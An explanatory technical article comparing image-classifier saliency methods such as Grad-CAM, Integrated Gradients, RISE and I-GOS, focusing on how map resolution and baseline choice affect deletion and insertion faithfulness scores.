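# Comparing saliency maps of different resolutions: class activation maps, pixel-level attributions and the scores used to rank them

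## What saliency maps are and how deletion and insertion score them

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class, such as "goldfish" or "cow". A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each part of one image mattered to the probability of one class. Researchers also call it a heatmap or an attribution map, and usually display it as a layer of colour over the image. Most tests of saliency maps use only the order of the scores, so in practice a map is a ranking of the parts of an image from most to least important.

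Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show how a saliency map can be useful. They gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, and it assigned some probability to "cow". The saliency map for "cow" had its highest scores on the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training pictures included few black sheep.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network, as are most of the classifiers in this literature. A convolutional layer slides small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across its input and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map. Layers often output a smaller grid than they receive, so a feature map deep in the network can have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

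Many saliency methods use feature maps, and many others use gradients. A gradient lists the rates at which an output changes when each input value changes by a tiny amount. If a pixel has a large gradient, a small change to it changes the class score a lot. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, point out that the function a deep network computes is highly nonlinear, so the effect of an infinitesimal change need not resemble the effect of removing a whole region.

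### Why nobody can simply check the map

Saliency maps are hard to test because there is usually no correct map to compare them with. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason why comparing saliency methods remains difficult.

Human opinion is the obvious substitute, but it can penalise a correct map. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, or a cow by the grass, so a map that correctly marks the road loses points. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) describes a similar medical case, in which a model trained to find fractures in X-rays appeared to rely on the plaster cast. The absence of something can also be evidence.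 *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) notes that the missing strokes on the left partly distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8, so an outline of the whole digit explains little.

Judging maps by their appearance is no safer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods produce maps that hardly depend on the model, and compared them to edge detectors, which trace outlines without any training. Yona and Greenfeld later argued that the choice of tasks had confounded some of these results. Their objection may vindicate particular methods, but it doesn't show that visual inspection is a reliable test.

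Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing a map looks to a person. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, regardless of what a person would expect it to use. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a map can look sharp without being faithful, and that a faithful map can expose the model's use of an unintended shortcut. Deletion and insertion are attempts to measure faithfulness by experiment, using only the model, the picture and the map, without annotation.

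### The two scores, step by step

The deletion score is based on the idea that if a map highlights the pixels that caused a prediction, removing them should make the predicted class's probability drop quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues compute the score as follows.

1. Rank the pixels by their saliency scores, highest first.
2. Replace the next batch of pixels in the ranking with the pixels at the same positions in a baseline image, a grey, blurred or otherwise uninformative picture.
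3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat until nothing of the original is left, then plot the probability against the fraction of pixels replaced.
5. Take the area under the curve. Lower is better.

The insertion score instead starts from the baseline image, puts the original pixels back in the same order, highest-ranked first, and again takes the area under the probability curve. A higher score is better, since with a good map the class probability should recover after only a few pixels are restored.

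Write $p_k$ for the class probability after $k$ of $K$ equal batches. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips beneath them, which gives

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{K-1} + \frac{p_K}{2}\right).$$

In an invented example, a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for "goldfish", and the test replaces a fifth of the pixels at a time.

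| Fraction replaced or restored | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Probability under insertion | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The deletion score is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.00) = 0.258. The insertion score is 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.88 + 0.45) = 0.648. A second map whose deletion curve ran 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00 would score 0.43 and rank below the first. Both deletion curves begin and end at the same values because neither the untouched picture nor the baseline depends on the map, so only the points in between can make the scores differ. A test with a single batch would have no such points and would give every map a deletion score of 0.45.

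The number of batches can affect the score considerably. Suppose the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.50 within the first 2% of pixels and then stayed level up to 20%. The true area of the first strip would be 0.104, but the straight line in the calculation above gives 0.14. That error of 0.036 is more than twice the gap between two methods in the original experiments. On ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.1076 for their own method, RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, and 0.1232 for Grad-CAM, which works from feature maps.

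There is no standard number of pixels to change at each step. Englebert and colleagues use 224 steps of 224 pixels each. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) uses steps of 5%, stops at 45%, and plots the model's accuracy over many images instead of a probability. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses very large images in which the evidence may be tiny, and spaces the deletion steps logarithmically so that the early part of the curve has more points.

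### What the baseline does to the number

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each score. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the picture, because pixels pasted onto a plain canvas make sharp edges, and the classifier may label an oval patch on grey as a balloon. For deletion, they filled the removed pixels with a constant value, because blurring a small region barely removes it. A good classifier can still infer what was there from the surroundings and the little that survives the blur.

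Qi and colleagues found that this blur did not always bring the classifier's confidence down to zero, so they used a stronger one for both deletion and insertion. They measured an insertion score of 0.5637 for RISE on ResNet-50, compared with 0.7267 in the original paper, and attributed the difference to the baseline.

A shift of that kind does not always move all methods' scores equally, so it can distort comparisons between them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier built from transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. When the removed patches were painted black, the best method had a deletion score of 0.346 and a random ranking had 0.355. When the network instead ignored the removed patches altogether, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. An unsuitable baseline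 can therefore nearly erase the difference between a good map and a random one. The top two methods also changed places between black and other fills, but this matters less because the margins were well inside the confidence intervals.

Both scores also depend on the classifier. All four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues tested had higher insertion scores (better) and higher deletion scores (worse) on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, an older and less accurate network. This is probably because a more confident classifier's deletion curve starts higher and its insertion curve ends higher, which increases the area under both. Scores from different classifiers are therefore not comparable, even for the same method on the same pictures.

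### Pixel flipping, MoRF and LeRF

Deletion resembles an older test called pixel flipping. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues took black-and-white images of handwritten digits, flipped pixels in the order of their saliency scores and tracked how the prediction changed. In one trial they flipped the pixels of a 3 that counted most strongly against its being an 8, and the prediction changed to 8 partway through. The test is still called pixel flipping when it is used on colour images, where the pixels are replaced with some filler.

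Samek and colleagues generalised the procedure from single pixels to regions. The piece of image that a test ranks and removes as a whole is its removal unit, and theirs was a square of 9×9 pixels, which they overwrote with random values. They named the order "most relevant first", or MoRF, and measured the area over the curve instead of under it. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the classifier's output after the removal of $k$ regions, their score for one picture is

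$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

the average drop over $L$ removals, and higher is better. They removed only the first 100 regions, about 16% of the image, on the grounds that the order of the irrelevant parts is of little interest. Apart from where it stops and how it fills the gaps, this is the deletion score turned upside down. The starting value $f(x^{(0)})$ is the same for every map, so with equal steps and weights the area over the curve and the area under it put maps in the same order.

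The opposite test removes the least relevant parts first (LeRF), so a good map keeps the probability high for as long as possible. LeRF is nearly the same test as insertion. After LeRF removes the lowest-ranked 80% of the image, the top 20% remains on a baseline, which is the same picture insertion produces after restoring 20%. If both tests use the same baseline and removal unit, the LeRF curve is the insertion curve read from right to left, and the areas under the two curves are equal.

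Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area, while Englebert and colleagues subtract deletion from insertion. If the baseline and removal units match, these are the same score. Like the two areas it is computed from, this score is sensitive to how the removed pixels are filled. Kakati and Puhan's method clearly beat its closest rival when they filled those pixels with the mean colour, but only matched it when they used blur.

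### When the two scores disagree

Subtracting one score from the other also hides the cases where they conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example, using a model with four input features and an output of 20 when all four are present. One explanation ranks features 2 and 3 highest, and another ranks 3 and 4 highest. Keeping only the top pair gives an output of 7 for the first explanation and 6 for the second, so the first wins a one-step insertion test. Removing the top pair leaves 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second wins a one-step deletion test. The tests disagree even though adding a feature never lowers this model's output, because insertion measures whether features are sufficient to produce the prediction and deletion measures whether they are necessary for it.

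Nielsen and colleagues describe the same contradiction as a known problem on real images, where methods that do well on deletion do badly on insertion. They take it as a sign that the scores may not measure faithfulness. Qi and colleagues say that each score compensates for the other's weakness, because deletion alone rewards maps that break the prediction with a few odd pixels the model never relied on, while insertion alone doesn't penalize blurry maps. That is a good reason to report both scores, but it doesn't settle which of two methods is better when each wins on one score.

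The area under a pixel-flipping curve is a single number, so it can hide changes in how fast the curve falls. In the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), for example, the curve for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the picture, falls faster than any other at first and then stalls.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues warned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that researchers calculate such metrics inconsistently and that the resulting rankings of methods can be untrustworthy. The scores have since gained influence. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a saliency method to optimise deletion and insertion directly, so the method will take on any bias in them.

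One such bias concerns resolution. For a 224×224-pixel image on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM computes a 7×7 grid of 49 values, while Integrated Gradients computes one value per pixel, or 50,176. Each Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 pixels, so a deletion test that removes 224 pixels at a time removes less than a quarter of a cell in its first step. The method used to enlarge the grid determines the order of the pixels within that cell. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, which tested each map on its own grid, Integrated Gradients had the better deletion score and Grad-CAM had the better insertion score. Either result could reflect how well the method found the model's evidence or only the size of the regions it ranked, and the area under the curve does not separate the two.

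## Where a map's resolution comes from

The grid of a saliency map depends on what the method computes. Grad-CAM adds up feature maps, so its grid is as coarse as theirs, while Integrated Gradients computes a derivative for every pixel. For methods that hide parts of the image, the user sets the grid by choosing the size and shape of those parts. The figures below are for images of 224×224 pixels, the usual input size in this literature.

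### Class activation maps

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map (CAM) for networks that average each feature map from the last convolutional layer into a single number (global average pooling). A final layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

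Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight of feature map $k$ in the score of class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

$$s_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form changes the order of the sums and gives a separate number $M^c_{ij}$ for each cell. These numbers are the CAM, and the class score is their average. Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2×2 cells. One responds to wheels and has the values 4, 0, 0, 0. The other responds to grass and has the values 0, 0, 2, 2. If the weights for "car" are 3 and −1, the CAM is 12, 0, −2, −2. Its average is 2, which is also the class score.

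Many networks don't end this way. VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16, has three fully connected layers after its convolutional layers, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with an average gradient:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right).$$

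The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the cells that count in favour of the class. In a network with the final layers that CAM requires, such as ResNet-50, the gradient at every cell is $w^c_k/Z$. Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that CAM and Grad-CAM then give the same map, up to a constant factor that disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

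On other networks, averaging the gradients can produce a misleading map. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in both of its two cells, and the gradients there are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells the same positive value, although increasing the second would lower the score. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives 3 and −1. Its map has the same number of cells as Grad-CAM's at the same layer, although its name stands for "high-resolution class activation mapping".

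### From 224×224 pixels to 7×7 cells

A convolutional network shrinks its feature maps in two ways. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filters two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small windows, typically 2×2 or 3×3 cells, and keeps only the largest value in each. Shrinking the maps reduces computation. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) double the number of filters whenever they halve the maps' width and height, so that each layer takes about the same time.

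The ResNet-50 halves the width and height of the grid five times. The first convolution reduces 224×224 pixels to 112×112 cells, and a max-pooling layer reduces these to 56×56. Three later groups of layers each begin by halving the grid again, to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. Since $2^5 = 32$, each cell of the last feature maps corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square, or 2.04% of the image.

VGG19 also halves its grid five times, always by max-pooling. Its convolutions have a stride of 1 and leave the grid's size unchanged, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) describe in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. But the fifth max-pooling layer comes after the last convolution, so the last convolutional feature maps still have 14×14 cells, each corresponding to 16×16 pixels. Grad-CAM maps therefore have four times as many cells on VGG19 as on ResNet-50, only because of where the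 last halving occurs.

Changing the network can produce a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of the GoogLeNet classifier, which raised its grid from 7×7 to 14×14. They drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with boxes drawn by people. The error rate, allowing five guesses per image, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. However, they had also added a new convolutional layer and retrained the network, so the finer maps came from a different classifier, whose error in naming the main object was 35.0%, up from 31.9%.

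### Why the last layer, and what it costs

Earlier layers have finer grids, but their features are less specific to any class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked for the patterns that most strongly activated individual feature maps in a network with five convolutional layers. They found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. A map of edges can be detailed without helping much to explain why the network predicted "dog" rather than "cat".

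Fully connected layers come after the convolutional layers, but they discard the spatial arrangement. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore regard the last convolutional layers as the best compromise between meaning and position. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is still the common choice and describes CAMs from shallower layers as finer but noisier.

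Low-resolution maps lose detail. In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM clearly locates a cat, but the map is too coarse to show why the network called it a "tiger cat". They suspected that the stripes were the reason, and multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a full-resolution, gradient-based map to bring out the stripes, ears and eyes. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who may need to see whether a mole's irregular border mattered, which a blob over the whole mole cannot show.

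Software normally enlarges the grid to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between cell centres by weighted averaging. The enlarged map has 50,176 values, but on ResNet-50 all of them are computed from the original 49.

A cell also depends on pixels outside the square beneath it. Each 3×3 convolution takes in a cell's neighbours, so three consecutive layers cover 7×7 positions, and pooling widens the area further. In VGG19, one cell of the last convolutional layer has a window of 252×252 pixels, which is larger than the whole image. The pixels near the middle of this window usually matter most, so it makes sense to draw the cell's value there. But the 16×16 square under the cell only shows where its response lies, and the evidence behind that response may extend well beyond the square.

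### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the gradient all the way back to the image. If $x$ is the image, the map is

$$\nabla_x s_c(x),$$

which has one entry for every colour value of every pixel. Combining the three colours leaves one number per pixel, so the grid is always as fine as the image, regardless of how small the feature maps become inside the network.

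A gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose a class score depends on one pixel, rising from 0 to 1 as the pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5 and then staying level. When the pixel is fully bright, the gradient is 0, although blacking it out would lower the score from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, also gives 0 here.

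Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

With a black baseline, the gradient in the example is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the change in brightness, also 1, gives the pixel the full score of 1. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over a limited number of steps, usually 20 according to Qi and colleagues.

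Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, pixels that match the baseline get a value of zero whatever the network does with them, and pixels that differ strongly from it tend to get large values. Qi and colleagues, who used a grey baseline, saw many false positives on white and black pixels. Some of the fine detail in such a map therefore comes from the image itself. The same applies to Input×Gradient. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe the image in that method as a filter that doesn't depend on the model.

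### Where the noise in gradients comes from

Gradient maps of ordinary classifiers often look like television static, with high and low values side by side. This irregularity comes from how the network's output responds to individual pixels. Calculation errors don't explain it, because backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, is exact apart from rounding.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the high-frequency noise in gradients to the operations that shrink the feature maps. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the class score to the pixels, one layer at a time. At a max-pooling layer, the whole gradient goes to the cell that had the largest value, because a tiny change in any other cell would leave the output unchanged. If a gradient of 1 reaches a 2×2 window, the four cells receive 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average-pooling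 would give each of them 0.25. Strided convolutions also use neighbouring cells unequally. When a 3×3 filter moves two positions at a time, some cells fall under four filter positions, some under two and some under one. Either operation can leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Muzellec and colleagues split saliency maps into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are patterns that change gradually across the image, and high frequencies are patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Across 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that hide parts of the image, and Grad-CAM lay in between. When they traced the gradient back through a version of ResNet-50 with several max-pooling layers, high-frequency content jumped at each of those layers. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so training is not needed to produce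 the effect. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the trend.

They then tested how much the high frequencies matter. A gradient predicts how the output responds to a small change in the image. Removing the high frequencies made this prediction only slightly worse, while shuffling the gradient's values or setting them to zero made it much worse. The coarser patterns therefore contain most of the gradient's information about how the network responds to small changes, which is the argument for filtering out the rest.

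Shrinking operations can't be the whole explanation, though. Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with versions of the same networks given adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes in pixels. The gradient maps of these robust versions showed recognisable outlines, such as that of a goblet, even though the networks still used strides and pooling. Training can evidently suppress much of the noise that the architecture tends to create. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, from 76% of test images classified correctly by the ordinary ResNet-50 to 56% by the robust one.

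Bansal and colleagues also added random noise to each image and compared the gradient maps before and after. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was roughly 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged less than about 0.03. The noise was fairly strong, but the ordinary networks' maps kept almost none of their original pixel ranking, which is the only information that deletion and insertion scores use from a map.

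### Methods that hide parts of the image

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

The resolution depends on the width of the square and the stride, which is the distance the square moves each time. In their comparison with RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used a square of 64×64 pixels and a stride of 8. If the square stays inside the image, it has $(224-64)/8 + 1 = 21$ positions in each direction, which gives a grid of 21×21. But each value measures the effect of hiding 8.2% of the image, and neighbouring squares share seven-eighths of their pixels. A smaller stride adds values but doesn't shrink the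 hidden region. Changing the width of the square can alter the map considerably. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the highlighted area around the flame of a match grew as they enlarged the square.

LIME uses superpixels instead of squares. An algorithm first divides the image into regions of similar colour or texture. LIME then hides random sets of these regions, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a simple linear model:

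$$f(x_z) \approx b + \sum_j v_j z_j.$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $x_z$ is the altered image, $f$ is the class probability, and $b$ is a constant. The fitted weight $v_j$ becomes the saliency of every pixel in superpixel $j$. With 50 superpixels, the average region would have about 1,000 pixels, nearly the same as a Grad-CAM cell on ResNet-50. The map looks more precise because its regions have sharp edges, but the segmentation algorithm sets those edges without using the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may therefore not capture the right regions.

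RISE is the method whose nominal resolution is most misleading. Its map is an average of the random masks that it applies to the image, with more weight on those that left the class probability high. For pixel $\lambda$ and $N$ random masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, the value is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, this would simply estimate the average probability when pixel $\lambda$ is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

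RISE starts with grids of 7×7 cells, each cell switched on or off with equal chance. It enlarges each grid to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation and cuts out a 224×224 piece at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 such masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They started with small grids because switching pixels independently can disturb the classifier in ways unrelated to the image's content, and because there are $2^{50{,}176}$ possible pixel masks, far too many to sample well, compared with $2^{49}$ for a 7×7 grid.

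Because of the random offsets, every pixel can get a different value, and Qi and colleagues accordingly list RISE as a 224×224 method. But each mask changes gradually over a distance of 30 to 40 pixels, and an average of such masks can't have sharp edges. The amount of blur is easiest to see if the class probability is just a sum of contributions $a_\mu$ from individual pixels. The formula then becomes, on average,

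$$S(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_\mu a_\mu\,\text{Cov}\big(M(\mu), M(\lambda)\big).$$

The covariance is large when the masks tend to hide pixels $\mu$ and $\lambda$ together, as they do for close neighbours. A single decisive pixel would therefore appear in the map as a soft blob roughly 50 pixels wide at half its peak value. Real classifiers are not sums of this kind, but the example shows how little detail the masks can resolve.

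Mask optimisation gives the user a direct choice of grid. Instead of averaging random masks, it searches for one mask $M$ that removes as little of the image as possible while reducing the class score as much as possible:

$$\min_M \; s_c\big(x \odot M + x' \odot (1-M)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1-M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\text{TV}(M).$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with the baseline. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises the amount removed, and TV, or total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring cells. The user can make $M$ a 7×7 grid, a 224×224 grid or anything in between, and enlarge it before applying it to the image. Qi and colleagues tried five resolutions with I-GOS, their variant of the method, which uses integrated gradients to guide the search. They found 28×28 maps more pleasing to look at, but needed 224×224 for thin objects such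 as a spider's legs. A strong TV penalty can leave a 224×224 mask with much less detail than its grid allows.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. With 16×16-pixel patches, a common size, a 224×224 image gives 14×14 patches. The standard design keeps the same patches from the first layer to the last, so a CAM has 14×14 cells whichever layer it comes from. Some other transformers, such as Swin, merge patches between some layers and end with 7×7.

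Each layer of the standard design can also move information between any two patches. By the last layer, a patch's numbers may represent content from elsewhere in the image, so its position is an even less reliable guide to where the evidence is than a cell's position in a convolutional network.

In a vision transformer, gradients still give every pixel its own value, and Muzellec and colleagues report results on one that are consistent with those on ResNet-50. The standard vision transformer has no max-pooling, but it reads the image with a very large stride of 16 pixels, which may be a source of the high frequencies in its gradients.

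### Grid resolution, effective resolution and explained depth

A map's grid resolution is the number of values it contains, and its effective resolution is the finest detail it carries. RISE and Integrated Gradients have the same grid resolution, but RISE has a lower effective resolution because it blurs everything over tens of pixels, while Integrated Gradients can give neighbouring pixels opposite signs. Fine detail can be unreliable. For example, the gradient rankings collapsed under added noise.

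Explained depth is a separate property, and concerns how much of the network the method attributes through. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, write the network as two parts in sequence,

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}.$$

The network first applies $f_{\text{pre}}$ to the image, and the saliency method then explains $f_{\text{explain}}$ in terms of the result. For gradient methods in their usual form, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing, so they explain the whole network. For Grad-CAM, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, that leaves only an average and a weighted sum before the softmax, so CAM can divide the class score exactly among its cells. Rao and colleagues argue that explaining only these last steps is much easier than explaining the entire network.

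The layer chosen for a CAM determines both its resolution and its explained depth, so coarse maps and shallow explanations often go together. But the two can be varied separately. Occlusion with a large square gives a coarse map of the whole network, and averaging an Integrated Gradients map over 32×32 blocks would produce a 7×7 grid without changing its explained depth. Explained depth, like resolution, is therefore a possible reason why Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients score differently.

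The table uses the settings described above. The LIME row assumes 50 superpixels, and the mask optimisation row a 28×28 grid.

| Method | Grid resolution | Cell size and share of image | Effective resolution | Explained depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM or Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 7×7 | 32×32 pixels, 2.04% | One cell at best | Layers after the last convolution |
| Grad-CAM, VGG19 | 14×14 | 16×16 pixels, 0.51% | One cell at best | Layers after the last convolution |
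| Grad-CAM, vision transformer with 16-pixel patches | 14×14 | 16×16 pixels, 0.51% | One patch at best | Layers after the chosen one |
| Gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | 224×224 | 1 pixel, 0.002% | Down to one pixel, but noisy | Whole network |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square, stride 8 | 21×21 | 8×8 pixels per step, 0.13%; 64×64 per square, 8.2% | Limited mainly by the square | Whole network |
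| LIME | 50 irregular regions | About 1,000 pixels on average, 2% | One superpixel | Whole network |
| RISE | 224×224 | 1 pixel, 0.002% | Roughly 50 pixels | Whole network |
| Mask optimisation | 28×28, chosen by the user | 8×8 pixels, 0.13% | One cell or coarser, depending on the smoothness penalty | Whole network |

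## How scores change when each map is tested on its own grid

Mask optimisation lets the user choose the grid, so researchers can use it to test how much the scores depend on resolution while keeping the method the same. Qi and colleagues did this with I-GOS on 5,000 random ImageNet images. They made maps at up to five resolutions, from 224×224 down to 7×7, and scored each map on the grid used to compute it, before any enlargement.

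Testing each map on its own grid changes how many pixels are removed at a time, from blocks of 1,024 on a 7×7 grid to single pixels on a 224×224 grid. Removed pixels were replaced from the same strongly blurred image for every method and both scores, so the choice of fill does not affect the comparison.

### How I-GOS searches for a mask

I-GOS uses the objective already given for mask optimisation, which adds two penalties to the class score of the partly hidden image. Write $\text{up}(M)$ for the mask after bilinear enlargement to the size of the image, and

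$$h(M) = s_c\big(x \odot \text{up}(M) + x' \odot (1-\text{up}(M))\big)$$

for that class score. The cells with the lowest mask values rank as the most important.

Without the L1 penalty, $\lambda_1 \lVert 1-M \rVert_1$, hiding the entire image would be a very good solution. The total-variation penalty, $\lambda_2\,\text{TV}(M)$, favours removing adjacent cells. In a row of four cells, the masks 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both remove two cells and have the same L1 penalty. If total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring cells, it is 2 for the first mask and 3 for the second.

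Fong and Vedaldi had introduced this kind of search in 2017, under the name Mask, using ordinary gradients. An ordinary gradient shows which small change to the current mask would lower the objective fastest. Following it can lead to a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although much better masks exist elsewhere. Qi and colleagues observed that the search already has a good idea of where $h$ is low: the baseline image itself has almost no probability for the class. I-GOS therefore averages the gradient over a series of masks that fade from the current one towards the baseline:

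$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{r=1}^{S}\frac{\partial\, h\big(\tfrac{r}{S}M\big)}{\partial M},$$

with $S$ usually 20. This is the idea of Integrated Gradients, applied to the mask instead of the pixels. I-GOS then adds the ordinary gradients of the two penalties, which stop the mask from simply sliding all the way to the baseline, and tries out step sizes until one lowers the objective enough. It also adds fresh random noise to the image at each of the 20 points. The search usually takes 10 to 20 steps.

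I-GOS optimises for deletion and not for insertion, so its insertion score depends on whether the cells whose removal destroys a prediction are also enough to restore it.

### The scores on ResNet-50

Each entry below gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better), to three decimals. The differences discussed afterwards use the unrounded scores.

| Method | 224×224 | 112×112 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 |
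|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.047 / 0.496 | 0.075 / 0.509 | 0.115 / 0.556 | 0.156 / 0.596 | 0.226 / 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | – | – | 0.168 / 0.652 |
| RISE | 0.120 / 0.564 | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.091 / 0.292 | – | – | – | – |
| I-GOS | 0.042 / 0.585 | 0.070 / 0.594 | 0.106 / 0.599 | 0.139 / 0.639 | 0.161 / 0.663 |

When I-GOS's resolution drops from 224×224 to 7×7, its deletion score worsens from 0.042 to 0.161, while its insertion score improves from 0.585 to 0.663. If the probability stayed at 0.90 during deletion and then fell straight to zero, a deletion score of 0.042 would put the fall at about 2,300 removed pixels, and a score of 0.161 at about 9,000.

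Only comparisons within a column hold the grid fixed, so Grad-CAM should be compared with the 7×7 versions of Mask and I-GOS. At 7×7, I-GOS beats Grad-CAM by 0.007 on deletion and 0.011 on insertion. Changing the grid of I-GOS moves its deletion score by 0.119 and its insertion score by 0.079, about 17 and 7 times those gaps. A table that listed I-GOS only at 224×224 would show it far ahead of Grad-CAM on deletion and well behind on insertion, instead of slightly ahead on both.

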